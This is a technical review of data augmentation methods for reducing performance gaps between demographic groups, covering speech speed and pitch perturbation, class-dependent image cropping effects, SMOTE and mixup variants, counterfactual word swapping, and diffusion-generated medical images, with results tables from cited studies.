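The usual speed factors of 0.9 and 1.1 cover only a small part of the range of human voices. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) uses 140 Hz as a typical pitch for men and 250 Hz for women. Speeding up a man's recording by a factor of 1.1 raises its pitch from 140 Hz to 154 Hz. Reaching 250 Hz would need a factor of about 1.8, which would shorten a 10-second recording to 5.6 seconds.

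Children's speech is even harder to imitate. To make adult recordings resemble it, *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) raises the pitch by a factor of 1.2 and slows the speaking rate to 0.8 times the original. No single $\alpha$ can do both, because speeding up a recording raises its pitch and rate together. Adding these altered recordings to the training data improved a keyword-spotting system, but less than the paper's proposed method did.

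Altering a recording cannot add vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation that the speaker did not use. For example, a French speaker of Dutch may replace a Dutch vowel with the nearest French one, and speeding up or slowing down a native speaker's recording won't produce that substitution. Children's speech differs from adults' in similar ways. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik et al., 2026) lists less precise articulation, more hesitations and a different way of running sounds together, in addition to differences in pitch and formants.

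Some researchers have designed alterations for a particular group. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) disturbs the phase of the signal to mimic the strained voice of spastic dysarthria, a speech disorder. *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise accents in English and Persian, finds the parts of the spectrogram the classifier relies on most, and hides them while training the speech recogniser. This targeted form of SpecAugment removes evidence of an accent instead of adding accented examples.

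### Stretching everyone's recordings

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate: the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, 2015) recommended training on three versions of every recording, at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times its original speed. On 300 hours of English telephone calls, with total training time held roughly equal, the word error rate was 20.7% without alteration, 20.3% with tempo changes, 19.9% with vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) and 19.7% with speed perturbation. Longer training on the speed-perturbed recordings lowered it to 19.3%.

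Ko and colleagues did not report results by demographic group, but one half of their test set was harder than the other, partly because it had more foreign-accented speech. The error fell from 27.7% to 25.7% on the harder half and from 13.7% to 12.9% on the easier half. The gap between the halves shrank from 14.0 to 12.8 percentage points, but the proportional reductions in error were similar (7% and 6%).

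Patel and Scharenborg (2023) do break their results down by group in *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias*. They trained a Dutch recogniser on 433 hours of speech from native adults aged 18 to 65 and tested it on groups missing from the training data. The table gives percentage word error rates for read speech, with each group's gap to native adults in brackets.

| Group | No alteration | Speed perturbation | Speed perturbation and SpecAugment |
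|---|---|---|---|
| Native adults | 9.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Native teenagers | 22.1 (12.5) | 20.5 (13.5) | 18.8 (11.8) |
| Native speakers over 65 | 28.1 (18.5) | 27.2 (20.2) | 26.0 (19.0) |
| Native children | 42.9 (33.3) | 36.7 (29.7) | 36.1 (29.1) |
| Non-native teenagers | 54.0 (44.4) | 55.6 (48.6) | 51.1 (44.1) |
| Non-native adults | 59.0 (49.4) | 61.2 (54.2) | 58.8 (51.8) |

Speed perturbation helped native children most, as expected of a method that imitates smaller speakers. It slightly raised the error for both non-native groups. Error fell a little for older speakers but more for native adults, so the older group's gap widened. Averaged over read speech and spoken dialogue with a machine, the gap rose from 29.1 to 29.8 points, even though the average error across the five groups fell. Patel and Scharenborg attribute this to the extra copies all coming from native adults, which skewed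 the training set further.

Adding SpecAugment cut the average gap to 26.9 points. Almost all of the reduction came from the dialogues, where the error for non-native teenagers fell from 59.9% without alteration to 52.6%. On read speech the average gap hardly changed (31.6 to 31.2). The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than the changes between columns, because the native adults' test recordings came from a different collection, made under different conditions.

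The same researchers also tried vocal tract length normalisation, the reverse of VTLP. It estimates how far each speaker's frequencies lie from those of a reference voice and warps them back, in training and in use, instead of adding warped copies. With a warp estimator trained only on native adults' speech, adding this to both alterations lowered the average gap from 26.9 to 25.3 points.

### Two ways to measure the same gap

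In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, a follow-up on the same groups, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained similar models and compared several measures of the gap. In the dialogue tests, adding speed perturbation and SpecAugment to the training reduced the average gap to native adults from 25.5 to 21.5 points. The average gap to native teenagers, the best-served of the five groups, grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points because the teenagers' error fell more than any other group's, from 38.6% to 26.4%.

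The ratio between two groups' error rates can also rise while the difference falls. On read speech, the children's error rate fell from 41.6% to 35.0% and the native adults' from 9.5% to 6.9%. The difference shrank by four percentage points, but the children's error rate went from 4.4 times the adults' to 5.1 times. A report that an alteration "reduced bias" therefore means little unless it names the measure, and the group error rates are more useful than either the ratio or the difference.

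Patel and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, meaning they continued its training on the native adults' unaltered recordings. Its error on read speech fell from 17.1% to 7.8% for native adults and rose from 58.1% to 60.8% for non-native adults.

### Stretching the recordings of the group served badly

Adding copies of only the non-native speech should reduce a training set's tilt towards native speakers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this for Dutch in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*. They began with 380 hours of native speech and added 36 hours from a second collection, including 14 hours from non-native speakers. This reduced the gap in error rate between native and non-native speakers from 28.8 to 15.8 points on read speech. Adding faster and slower copies of only the non-native recordings reduced it further,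 to 13.8 points. In dialogue, the copies reduced the gap from 16.4 to 12.9 points, while the native speakers' error rate stayed near 20%.

Those copies raised the non-native share of the data and also made the data more varied. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on unaltered copies, so their results don't distinguish the benefit of stretching from that of oversampling.

*Exploring data augmentation in bias mitigation against non-native-accented speech* (2023) compares more alterations for Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium. The non-native speakers in the study were mostly French-speaking. These are the main results for read speech, in percent.

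| Training data | Native | Non-native | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 hours of native speech | 30.2 | 51.8 | 21.6 |
| The same, with SpecAugment | 22.0 | 46.2 | 24.2 |
| With 20 hours of new recordings from both groups | 6.1 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| And speed perturbation of the new native recordings | 4.9 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| And speed perturbation of the new non-native recordings | 5.7 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| And pitch shifting of the new non-native recordings | 5.7 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
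| Best combination | 3.7 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

The last row combines several alterations with voice conversion, which gives a recording a different speaker's voice. SpecAugment alone helped both groups but widened the gap between them. The 20 hours of real recordings closed most of the gap, and altering the non-native recordings closed a little more.

The relative gap barely changed. Non-native speakers' error rate was 1.7 times that of native speakers at the start, and 1.8 times both after the new recordings were added and in the best combination. Both groups' errors fell at about the same rate, so the gap in percentage points shrank.

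Some of the improvement in the third row may have little to do with accent. When the researchers added only the 8.8 hours of non-native speech, the native speakers' error also fell, from 30.2% to 10.0%. The added recordings came from the same collection as the test set, so the model was probably learning that collection's microphones, tasks and texts. The test set is also small, with at most about a dozen non-native speakers.

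### Offsetting a shortage of women's voices

*No Pitch Left Behind* uses 504 hours of TED talks, in which women spoke about 30% of the segments. Its method alters the voice in a recording without changing the recording's length. The software draws a new typical pitch from a bell curve centred on 250 Hz for a woman's voice or 140 Hz for a man's. To change the sex of the voice, it also multiplies the formants by 1.2 or 0.8. The version that worked best altered half of the recordings and chose the sex of each new voice at random, with equal odds, which raised the share of women's voices in the training data to about 40%.

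The method lowered women's word error rate on both test sets, but it narrowed the gap between women and men only on the set where women had started behind. On that set, of 12 talks, the women's error fell from 8.72% to 8.10% while the men's barely changed (6.59% and 6.62%), so the gap shrank from 2.1 to 1.5 points. On the other set, of 27 talks, the recogniser already made fewer errors on women's speech, possibly because more of the male speakers had foreign accents. The women's error fell from 8.51% to 7.67% and the men's from 10.79% to 10.50%, so the gap in the women's favour widened from 2.3 to 2.8 points.

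Most of the gain came from altering voices to resemble those of the other sex. When the researchers shifted only the pitch and kept it within the range of the speaker's own sex, women's error on the larger set was 8.46%, almost the same as without the method. Ordinary VTLP raised the error for both sexes on both sets. The biggest improvements were at pitches that are rare in the data, such as around 275 Hz for women, which fits the idea that the altered recordings help by adding examples where the data has few.

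A second version altered 70% of the men's recordings and 30% of the women's, always changing the sex of the voice. It raised the men's error on the smaller set to 7.02%. The researchers describe the resulting mix as half and half, but by those proportions about 70% of the voices would be women's, so this version may have shifted the mix too far.

Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology*, used pitch shifting to reduce a similar gap in software that detects speech disorders in children, where earlier models had done worse for girls. Their best model scored 0.961 for girls and 0.949 for boys at telling disordered from typical speech, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of their smaller models still did worse for girls, and the test set had 53 children. The result is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it provides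 little evidence about pitch shifting because they also changed the models and did not report a run without the pitch shift.

### Children's and impaired speech with recent recognisers

Large recognisers were trained on far more voices than the Dutch and Flemish models, yet gaps for some speakers are still wide. Goodarzi and colleagues tested the small version of Whisper and measured word error rates of 19.8% on children telling stories and 22.2% on children talking to a science tutor. Fine-tuning on 9.5 hours of real storytelling cut the first rate to 8.8% but the second only to 21.7%.

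Training on one set of children did not help much with the other, even though their ages overlapped, which suggests that children's pitch and formants did not cause most of the errors. The model had apparently learned mostly the vocabulary, style and recording conditions of the stories. Raising the pitch of recordings would not add any of these.

Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, fine-tuned a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. They grouped 124 new speakers by how well an unadapted Whisper transcribed them. On sentences absent from the training data, the character error rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9% for the easiest speakers and from 51.9% to 30.6% for the hardest, who gained most in both percentage points and proportion. Because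 the training data were real recordings of impaired speech, the results show how much such recordings can help, but not what stretching would do.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried many smaller changes to their system. Several had no effect on overall results but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

### When an altered image no longer fits its label

In image recognition, the most common alteration is random resized cropping. The software picks a window covering 8% to 100% of the picture, with the window's width between three quarters and four thirds of its height, and stretches it to a fixed square. In a photograph of 400 by 300 pixels, the smallest square window is about 98 pixels on each side, and the software might enlarge it to 176. The model therefore trains on objects at many sizes, positions and proportions. Changes to brightness, contrast and colour imitate different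 cameras and lighting.

All of these alterations assume that the label still fits the result. A small piece of a zebra still shows stripes, but a small piece of a photograph labelled "academic gown" may show only the hat. Shifting the colours does no harm when the task is to tell cars from bicycles, but it does a lot of harm when the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The effect of an alteration could also differ between groups of people. A colour shift that leaves a rash visible on pale skin might hide it on dark skin, where the redness is fainter, and the altered picture would still be labelled "rash".

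*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) measured how quickly labels become unreliable as images are altered more strongly. It took six networks already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and tested them on smaller and smaller crops. The networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, while accuracy on others began to fall when about half of it was gone. The effects of colour changes and blanked-out patches also differed between classes. An alteration of equal strength therefore leaves some classes with mostly good examples and others with many mislabelled ones, even if the original dataset was balanced. The paper also proves that a model that fits such mislabelled examples exactly must be wrong about the true answer somewhere.

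They then trained a ResNet-50 many times with increasingly strong cropping. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. By a statistical test at the 95% level, cropping failed to help 4.5% of the classes, compared with 1.0% or less in two newer types of network. An L2 penalty, the regulariser that reweighting and group DRO need in order to work, also failed to help 30% of the classes in the same ResNet-50.

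The harm can also carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues kept the trained network and fitted only a new last layer to recognise plant and animal species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% if the network had been trained on cropped pictures. A developer who downloads a ready-made network inherits such effects without having chosen the alteration.

### Adjusting the alteration class by class

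When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images of the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes fell just as fast as before.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found why cropping can lower accuracy on some classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "car" and "wheel", but a tight crop of a car often shows only a wheel and is still labeled "car". The model learns to label wheels as cars, so its accuracy on "wheel" falls. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't fix this, because the misleading examples come from the car pictures. The developer has to crop the car pictures less tightly.

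Much of the reported damage also came from problems with the labels. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, and some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the models with labels that accept every correct answer. For the 50 classes that cropping had hurt most, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 5% to 1%. "Barn spider", the most striking case in the earlier paper, did best with the strongest cropping. Some of the harm was real, though. About half of the confusions on the worst-affected classes were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, and a tenth were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. Classes with fewer training images than the rest seemed especially vulnerable, with a fifth of them among the worst affected.

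Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy was to adjust the cropping strength only for classes to which the model wrongly assigned more and more images as cropping grew stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the strength that minimised the sum of two errors: images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the model missed. All other classes kept the strongest cropping. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the original labels.

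| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (windows from 8% of the picture) | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class (windows from 60%) | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjustment gained roughly 2.5 points on the harmed classes and lowered the average by about 0.1. Mild cropping for all classes would have gained twice as much on the harmed classes but lowered the average by two points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a different method, which also reduced uneven effects between classes, in tests on five datasets.

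These experiments compare classes of objects, but people from different groups can share the same label. An overlap between groups therefore need not cause confusion. An alteration does harm when it erases the evidence for a diagnosis or a word sooner in one group than in another. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with a milder alteration and comparing the two models' errors class by class. Making the same comparison group by group, on a validation set with group labels, would show a developer whether an alteration that raises average performance harms any group.

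## Blending, editing and generating new examples

Stretching a recording or cropping a photograph produces a new version of one original. Developers can also blend two examples, edit the part of an example that marks a person's group, or generate examples of people nobody has recorded. These methods range from a line of arithmetic to networks with a billion parameters. Each combines the existing data with an assumption about how people vary, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

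### Points between neighbours

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed a way to enlarge a rare class in a table of numbers. The software takes a record $x_i$ from the rare class, finds its five nearest neighbours within that class, picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and creates

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.3$, a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and a 70-year-old with 140 yield a 63-year-old with 147. To enlarge a demographic group, a developer can run the method within each combination of group and label, so that a synthetic patient from group B with the disease lies between two real ones.

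When a developer oversamples by copying records instead, a decision tree (a model that sorts records through a series of simple questions) can fit the copies with narrow rules that apply only to them. On mammogram data, Chawla and colleagues found that trees trained on heavily repeated records grew much larger than trees trained on SMOTE's synthetic records, and recognised the rare class less well.

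SMOTE assumes that points between two members of a class also belong to that class. This assumption fails when the class forms separate clusters with members of other classes between them. SMOTE also cannot generate examples outside the range of the existing data. If it paired examples at random, the new points would have only two thirds of the variance of the real ones, because $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$ averages 2/3 when the interpolation weight $\lambda$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Pairing close neighbours preserves more of the variance, but the new points are then near-copies of existing examples.

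Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the many variants of SMOTE. In the papers that introduced them, these variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong model and tune its cut-off.

Resampling also damages calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and a developer raises their share of the training data to 50%. An otherwise perfect model would then predict a risk of about 84% for a patient whose true risk is 10%.

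In an estimated 37% of applications, researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. A synthetic training record can then lie between a training patient and a test patient, which inflates the test result. Intharah and colleagues recommend using a strong model to compare any new method of this kind with class weights and a tuned cut-off. Their evidence comes from rare classes in tabular data, but the same comparison would be sensible for small demographic groups.

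### Blending people from different groups

*mixup* (2017) describes a method that blends any two examples, including examples with different labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels to make predictions change gradually from one example to another. A picture made of 70% cat and 30% dog, for example, gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The first image's share, $\lambda$, comes from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. A small $\alpha$ puts most draws close to 0 or 1, so most pictures hardly change, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the method becomes ordinary average-loss training.

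Ordinary mixup ignores groups. Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, choose the pairs deliberately. Their algorithm

- picks a record from an underrepresented combination of group and label;
- finds its nearest neighbours in a chosen second combination;
- blends the features, and gives the new record the label and group of whichever parent it lies closer to.

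Which examples to pair depends on the problem. Pairing examples from the same group with opposite labels sharpens the boundary between the two outcomes for that group. Pairing examples with the same label from different groups adds examples that lie between the groups and encourages the model to treat them alike.

Navarro and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the small group had 10 people with each label and the large group had 100. They measured fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive outcome. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, their method narrowed this gap and kept or slightly improved accuracy. On records of 20,100 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, it produced the smallest gap of the methods compared but slightly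 reduced accuracy. The experiments measured overall accuracy and the parity gap, so they don't show whether predictions for non-white students became more accurate.

Blending carries mistakes in the original labels into the new examples. If loan officers turned down qualified applicants from group B, blends of those applicants are labelled as bad risks too. *ProxiMix* (2024) proposes labels that also depend on how close a blended record is to others, and reports fairer results than ordinary pairwise mixup, particularly when the original labels were highly biased.

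### Fair Mixup with many groups

Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, use blended people to penalise unequal treatment. Take a random person $x_0$ from one group and $x_1$ from the other, and let $\mu(t)$ be the model's average prediction for the blends $(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The demographic parity gap is then

$$\left|\mu(1)-\mu(0)\right|=\left|\int_0^1\mu'(t)\,dt\right|\le\int_0^1\left|\mu'(t)\right|dt.$$

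Keeping the slope $\mu'(t)$ small along the whole path therefore keeps the gap small. In tests on tabular, image and text data, Chuang and Mroueh found that the resulting models stayed fairer on new data than models trained with the usual fairness constraints.

Their method handles two groups at a time. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tested it on up to 81 overlapping groups, defined by race, disability and combinations of the two. The data came from the American Community Survey for the ten most populous US states in four different years. The tasks were to predict whether a person had a job and whether their income was above the state's median. Up to 55 of the groups each made up at most 0.25% of the population, and the smallest had about 30 people on average.

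Each score in the table is the mean of two percentages, the gain in balanced accuracy and the reduction in the worst group's calibration error, both relative to average-loss training. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on people with and without the outcome. Every method slightly lowered balanced accuracy, so any positive score comes from better calibration. The last two rows use a correction that adjusts each group's predictions after training. Halevy and colleagues set aside a quarter of the training data for this correction.

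| Method | Job, all groups | Job, disabled people only | Income, all groups | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing batches by group | −2.7 | 2.1 | −3.0 | −12.3 |
| Plain mixup | 2.9 | −23.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.4 | 3.8 | −3.3 | −10.1 |
| Fair Mixup, equalised odds | −2.3 | 1.7 | −3.6 | −11.1 |
| Correction after training | 8.3 | −15.3 | 9.9 | −17.8 |
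| Plain mixup and correction | 10.4 | −29.3 | 11.6 | −11.4 |

Plain mixup beat all four versions of Fair Mixup in nine of the ten settings that Halevy and colleagues tried. The exception was the job task with disabled people as the only group, which is close to the setting Chuang and Mroueh designed Fair Mixup for. The model was already fairly well calibrated for this large group, so a modest rise in its error could be a large percentage increase.

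Fair Mixup combines balanced batches, blended examples and a fairness penalty. Balancing alone lowered the score in most settings, blending alone raised it in nearly all of them, and the effect of the penalty was inconclusive. Balancing works well with the four groups of Waterbirds. But with dozens of overlapping groups, each batch is built around one group, and the rest of the population is cut down to that group's size. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model then learns less about everyone else, including people in other small groups.

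### Swapping the words that mark a group

Because blending two sentences word by word produces nonsense, developers working with text use counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the words that mark a group and keeps everything else, including the label. For example, they rewrite "She repaired the engine" as "He repaired the engine" and train the model on both sentences.

Suppose a model has to sort biographies by occupation, and the training set contains 1,000 surgeons, 850 of them "he", and 1,000 nurses, 900 of them "she". Because of this spurious correlation, a model that used only the pronoun would be right 87.5% of the time. After the developer adds a swapped copy of every biography, each occupation has 1,000 biographies with "he" and 1,000 with "she", so the pronoun alone predicts occupation no better than chance. Oversampling the 150 female surgeons would also balance the surgeons,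 but it would repeat the same 150 biographies, whereas swapping uses all 1,000.

Only the words on the list change. A biography may still mention a first name, a women's hockey team or maternity leave, and the model can learn to use these clues instead. The copies also add no information about how women's biographies differ from men's in topic or style.

Swapping gendered words can produce ungrammatical sentences. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her report" but to "him" in "I met her", so a word list that always replaces "her" with "his" produces "I met his". Software that labels each word's grammatical role can distinguish the two uses. In languages with grammatical gender, other words may also have to change to keep the sentence grammatical. In Spanish, "la enfermera está cansada" (the nurse is tired) becomes "el enfermero está cansado", where the article and adjective change along with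 the noun.

Other swaps are grammatical but false, such as "Marie Curie won his second Nobel Prize" or "he gave birth in March". A false sentence may do little harm to a model that only sorts biographies, but it is a problem for a language model that people ask about history or medicine. Developers can leave sentences about named people and pregnancy unswapped, but those sentences then keep their original link to gender.

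Swapping can also make a label wrong. It assumes that the correct label would be the same for a person of the other sex, which is true for occupations but not for a diagnosis that depends on sex. In a dataset of toxic comments, replacing one identity term with another can turn an insult into an ordinary remark that is still labeled toxic.

Tabular data can be edited in a similar way. Halevy and colleagues describe a method by Sharma and colleagues that copies each person's record and flips the protected attribute, leaving the other features and the label unchanged. It reduced two measures of unfairness while preserving accuracy. When Navarro and colleagues added group-swapped copies to their simulated data, the parity gap became small, but accuracy fell to about 50%, possibly because the other features in the simulation also depended on the group, so a flipped copy combined one group's attribute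 with the other group's measurements.

### Generating the missing combinations

A generative model can create examples of a group without starting from a particular person's record. Most recent work on medical images uses diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a real image to get a noisy image $x_t$, and a network learns to estimate the noise by minimising

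$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ measures how far the noising has gone and $c$ describes the image, for instance "80-year-old woman, pneumonia". To create a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, guided by a description of the developer's choice. The usual procedure is to

1. take a diffusion model, often one that already generates everyday pictures, and continue training it on medical images;
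2. supply each image's disease and the patient's demographic group as the description;
3. request the combinations that the real data lack;
4. discard images in which a classifier or a physician cannot find the requested features;
5. train the diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together, or on the synthetic ones first.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on three tasks, without the filtering step. They sampled the groups in equal numbers for each disease and kept each disease as common as in the real data.

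One study trained a chest X-ray model on 201,055 images from one dataset and tested it on another. The average AUROC over five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. For skin photographs, the study limited the training set to at most 100 images from the underrepresented sex. On patients from Australia, the share of dangerous cancers that the model detected rose by 63.5% relative to the baseline, and the gap between the sexes fell to less than a seventh of its baseline size. Oversampling narrowed the gap only slightly in the same tests.

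The measured benefit of synthetic images depends on the baseline. On microscope images of lymph nodes, where the groups were hospitals, training with both synthetic images and colour changes raised accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over training with no augmentation, but by 3.2% over training with colour changes alone.

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds physicians' judgements to the generator's training. Physicians see two images for a description such as "above 75, demented" and choose the one that better shows the disease. The training then steers the generator towards images like those they chose. The method also trains the generator more often on rare combinations of disease and group.

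Li and colleagues report fairness improvements of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans. Each figure matches the average relative change in four measures. For skin images, one measure, a score of subgroup performance, tripled from 5.11 to 15.47, which counts as an improvement of about 200%. The other three measure gaps between skin tones, which shrank by 42% to 75%. For chest X-rays, the demographic parity gap between men and women started at only 1.61 and fell to 0.21.

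Training also gave more weight to groups on which the classifier was less accurate, so the generated images don't account for the whole gain. In a blinded test of 20 pairs per image type, experts judged that the generated image showed the disease better than a real one in 85% of pairs for skin images, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans.

### Whether a generator has anything new to add

The main objection to synthetic data is that a generator trained on a few examples of a group knows only those examples. Let $Q$ stand for the group's true distribution, $S$ for the real records and $\tilde S$ for records generated from them. Since $\tilde S$ depends on $Q$ only through $S$, information theory gives

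$$I(Q;\,S,\tilde S)=I(Q;\,S),$$

where $I$ measures how much the data reveal about the group. However many synthetic records the generator produces, the total does not grow.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, make this objection precise by separating the developer's training set from the source the generator learns from. If the two are the same, synthetic data can still smooth the boundary between classes, as other forms of regularisation do, but it cannot make up for people missing from the dataset. Studies they cite found that such data did about as well as oversampling and SMOTE, or at most modestly better. Synthetic data can help more if the generator's source contains relevant information that the training set lacks. The source might be a dataset from another hospital, a model pretrained on wider data, or expert knowledge, such as the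 physicians' choices in FairGen.

The skin experiment by Ktena and colleagues fits this account, since the generator had also learned from unlabelled photographs taken in Australia and Colombia. The chest X-ray experiment fits less well. The gap between the sexes shrank even though the generator had seen no images from the out-of-distribution test dataset, and its only extra images were those with uncertain diagnoses. Smoothing may be enough to explain this, and Ktena and colleagues view diffusion models as a form of regularisation. The improvement is therefore evidence that synthetic data can help without new information, though the generator did have a large training set of 201,055 real images.

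Pretraining on wider data does not guarantee a smaller gap either. Li and colleagues compared FairGen with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator pretrained on a huge collection of general pictures. When they adapted Stable Diffusion to skin images in the ordinary way and added its output to the training data, the demographic parity gap grew from 18.2 to 25.0. This may be because general pictures include plenty of dark skin but few examples of skin disease on it.

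*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a generator can produce images of a group without any examples of it. In the paper's chest X-ray data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 training images. The generator, CompDiff, encodes the three attributes separately and then combines them, so it can generate images for "Asian woman over 80" from what it has learned about Asian patients, women and people over 80.

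They removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and asked for images of them. By a standard measure of distance from real images, CompDiff came closest in all 16. Its average lead over FairDiffusion, a generator that reweights its training loss by group, was small enough to be due to chance. Two radiologists also rated images of the missing combinations without knowing their source:

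| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the requested finding (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | 0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | 0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2, which puts the demographics in the text prompt | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | 0.75 |

CompDiff fills the gap by assuming that the appearance of a combination follows from its parts. This seems reasonable for the shape of a chest, but it can fail when a disease looks different in the missing group. Li and colleagues give the example of psoriasis, which is often greyish or violet on dark skin and salmon pink on pale skin. If a generator's training images include dark skin but show psoriasis only on pale skin, it could produce pink patches on dark skin. The pictures might look realistic to a non-expert, and a classifier trained on them would learn the wrong colour for psoriasis on dark skin.

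Ktena and colleagues warn of similar failures. A generator may fail to produce some combinations, produce only one narrow type of case, or produce incorrect images that make the classifier confidently wrong.

### Mixing synthetic images with real ones or training on them first

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), who also developed CompDiff, measured how the order of training affects classifier performance in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They adapted Stable Diffusion to chest CT slices and generated 40,000 of them, 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age bands and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers by the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The table gives the mean score over ten groups defined by sex and age, and the worst group's score.

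| Training data | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 500 real slices mixed with the synthetic ones | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 real slices mixed with the synthetic ones | 0.852 | 0.309 |
| The synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

Mixing real and synthetic slices hurt performance when real slices were scarce, because synthetic slices outnumbered them 80 to 1 and the classifier learned the generator's artifacts. Training on the synthetic slices first and then on a few real ones, at a tenth of the learning rate, raised the worst group's score from 0.157 to 0.524 with almost the same data. This worked only if the synthetic slices were balanced across groups. When they followed the real group proportions, the result was worse than training on real slices alone.

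Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as matching the full dataset with 1% of the real data, but the 1% excludes the 62,829 labelled real slices they used to adapt the generator. Including those slices, the method used 63,414 real slices, more than the 58,499 in the full dataset. According to their description of the data splits, the slices used to train the generator were also the test set in this experiment, so part of the gain may be due to leakage.

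The CompDiff experiments give some independent support for training classifiers on synthetic X-rays first and real ones afterwards. Mixing the two showed no consistent advantage. With synthetic X-rays first, CompDiff's images gave better results than RoentGen-v2's in 40 of 48 configurations on each of two test datasets. This result compares two generators, so it doesn't show how much either adds to real data.

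### Synthetic test sets

A group with few training images usually has few test images too, so developers may be unable to measure its performance gap reliably. In the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also tried testing classifiers on generated slices. They tested five classifiers, all trained on real data, on a reference set of 71,037 real slices, a small set of 16,761 real slices and a synthetic set as large as the reference set.

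The synthetic set ranked seven groups in the same order as the reference (rank correlation 1.00), while the small real set reached only 0.61. The synthetic set was less reliable for estimating each group's score. For groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the small real set, the synthetic estimates were off by 0.081 on average and the real ones by 0.183, but for larger groups the synthetic estimates were off by 0.178 and the real ones by 0.070. The small real set had about 90 slices per patient, so 1,500 slices came from about 17 people.

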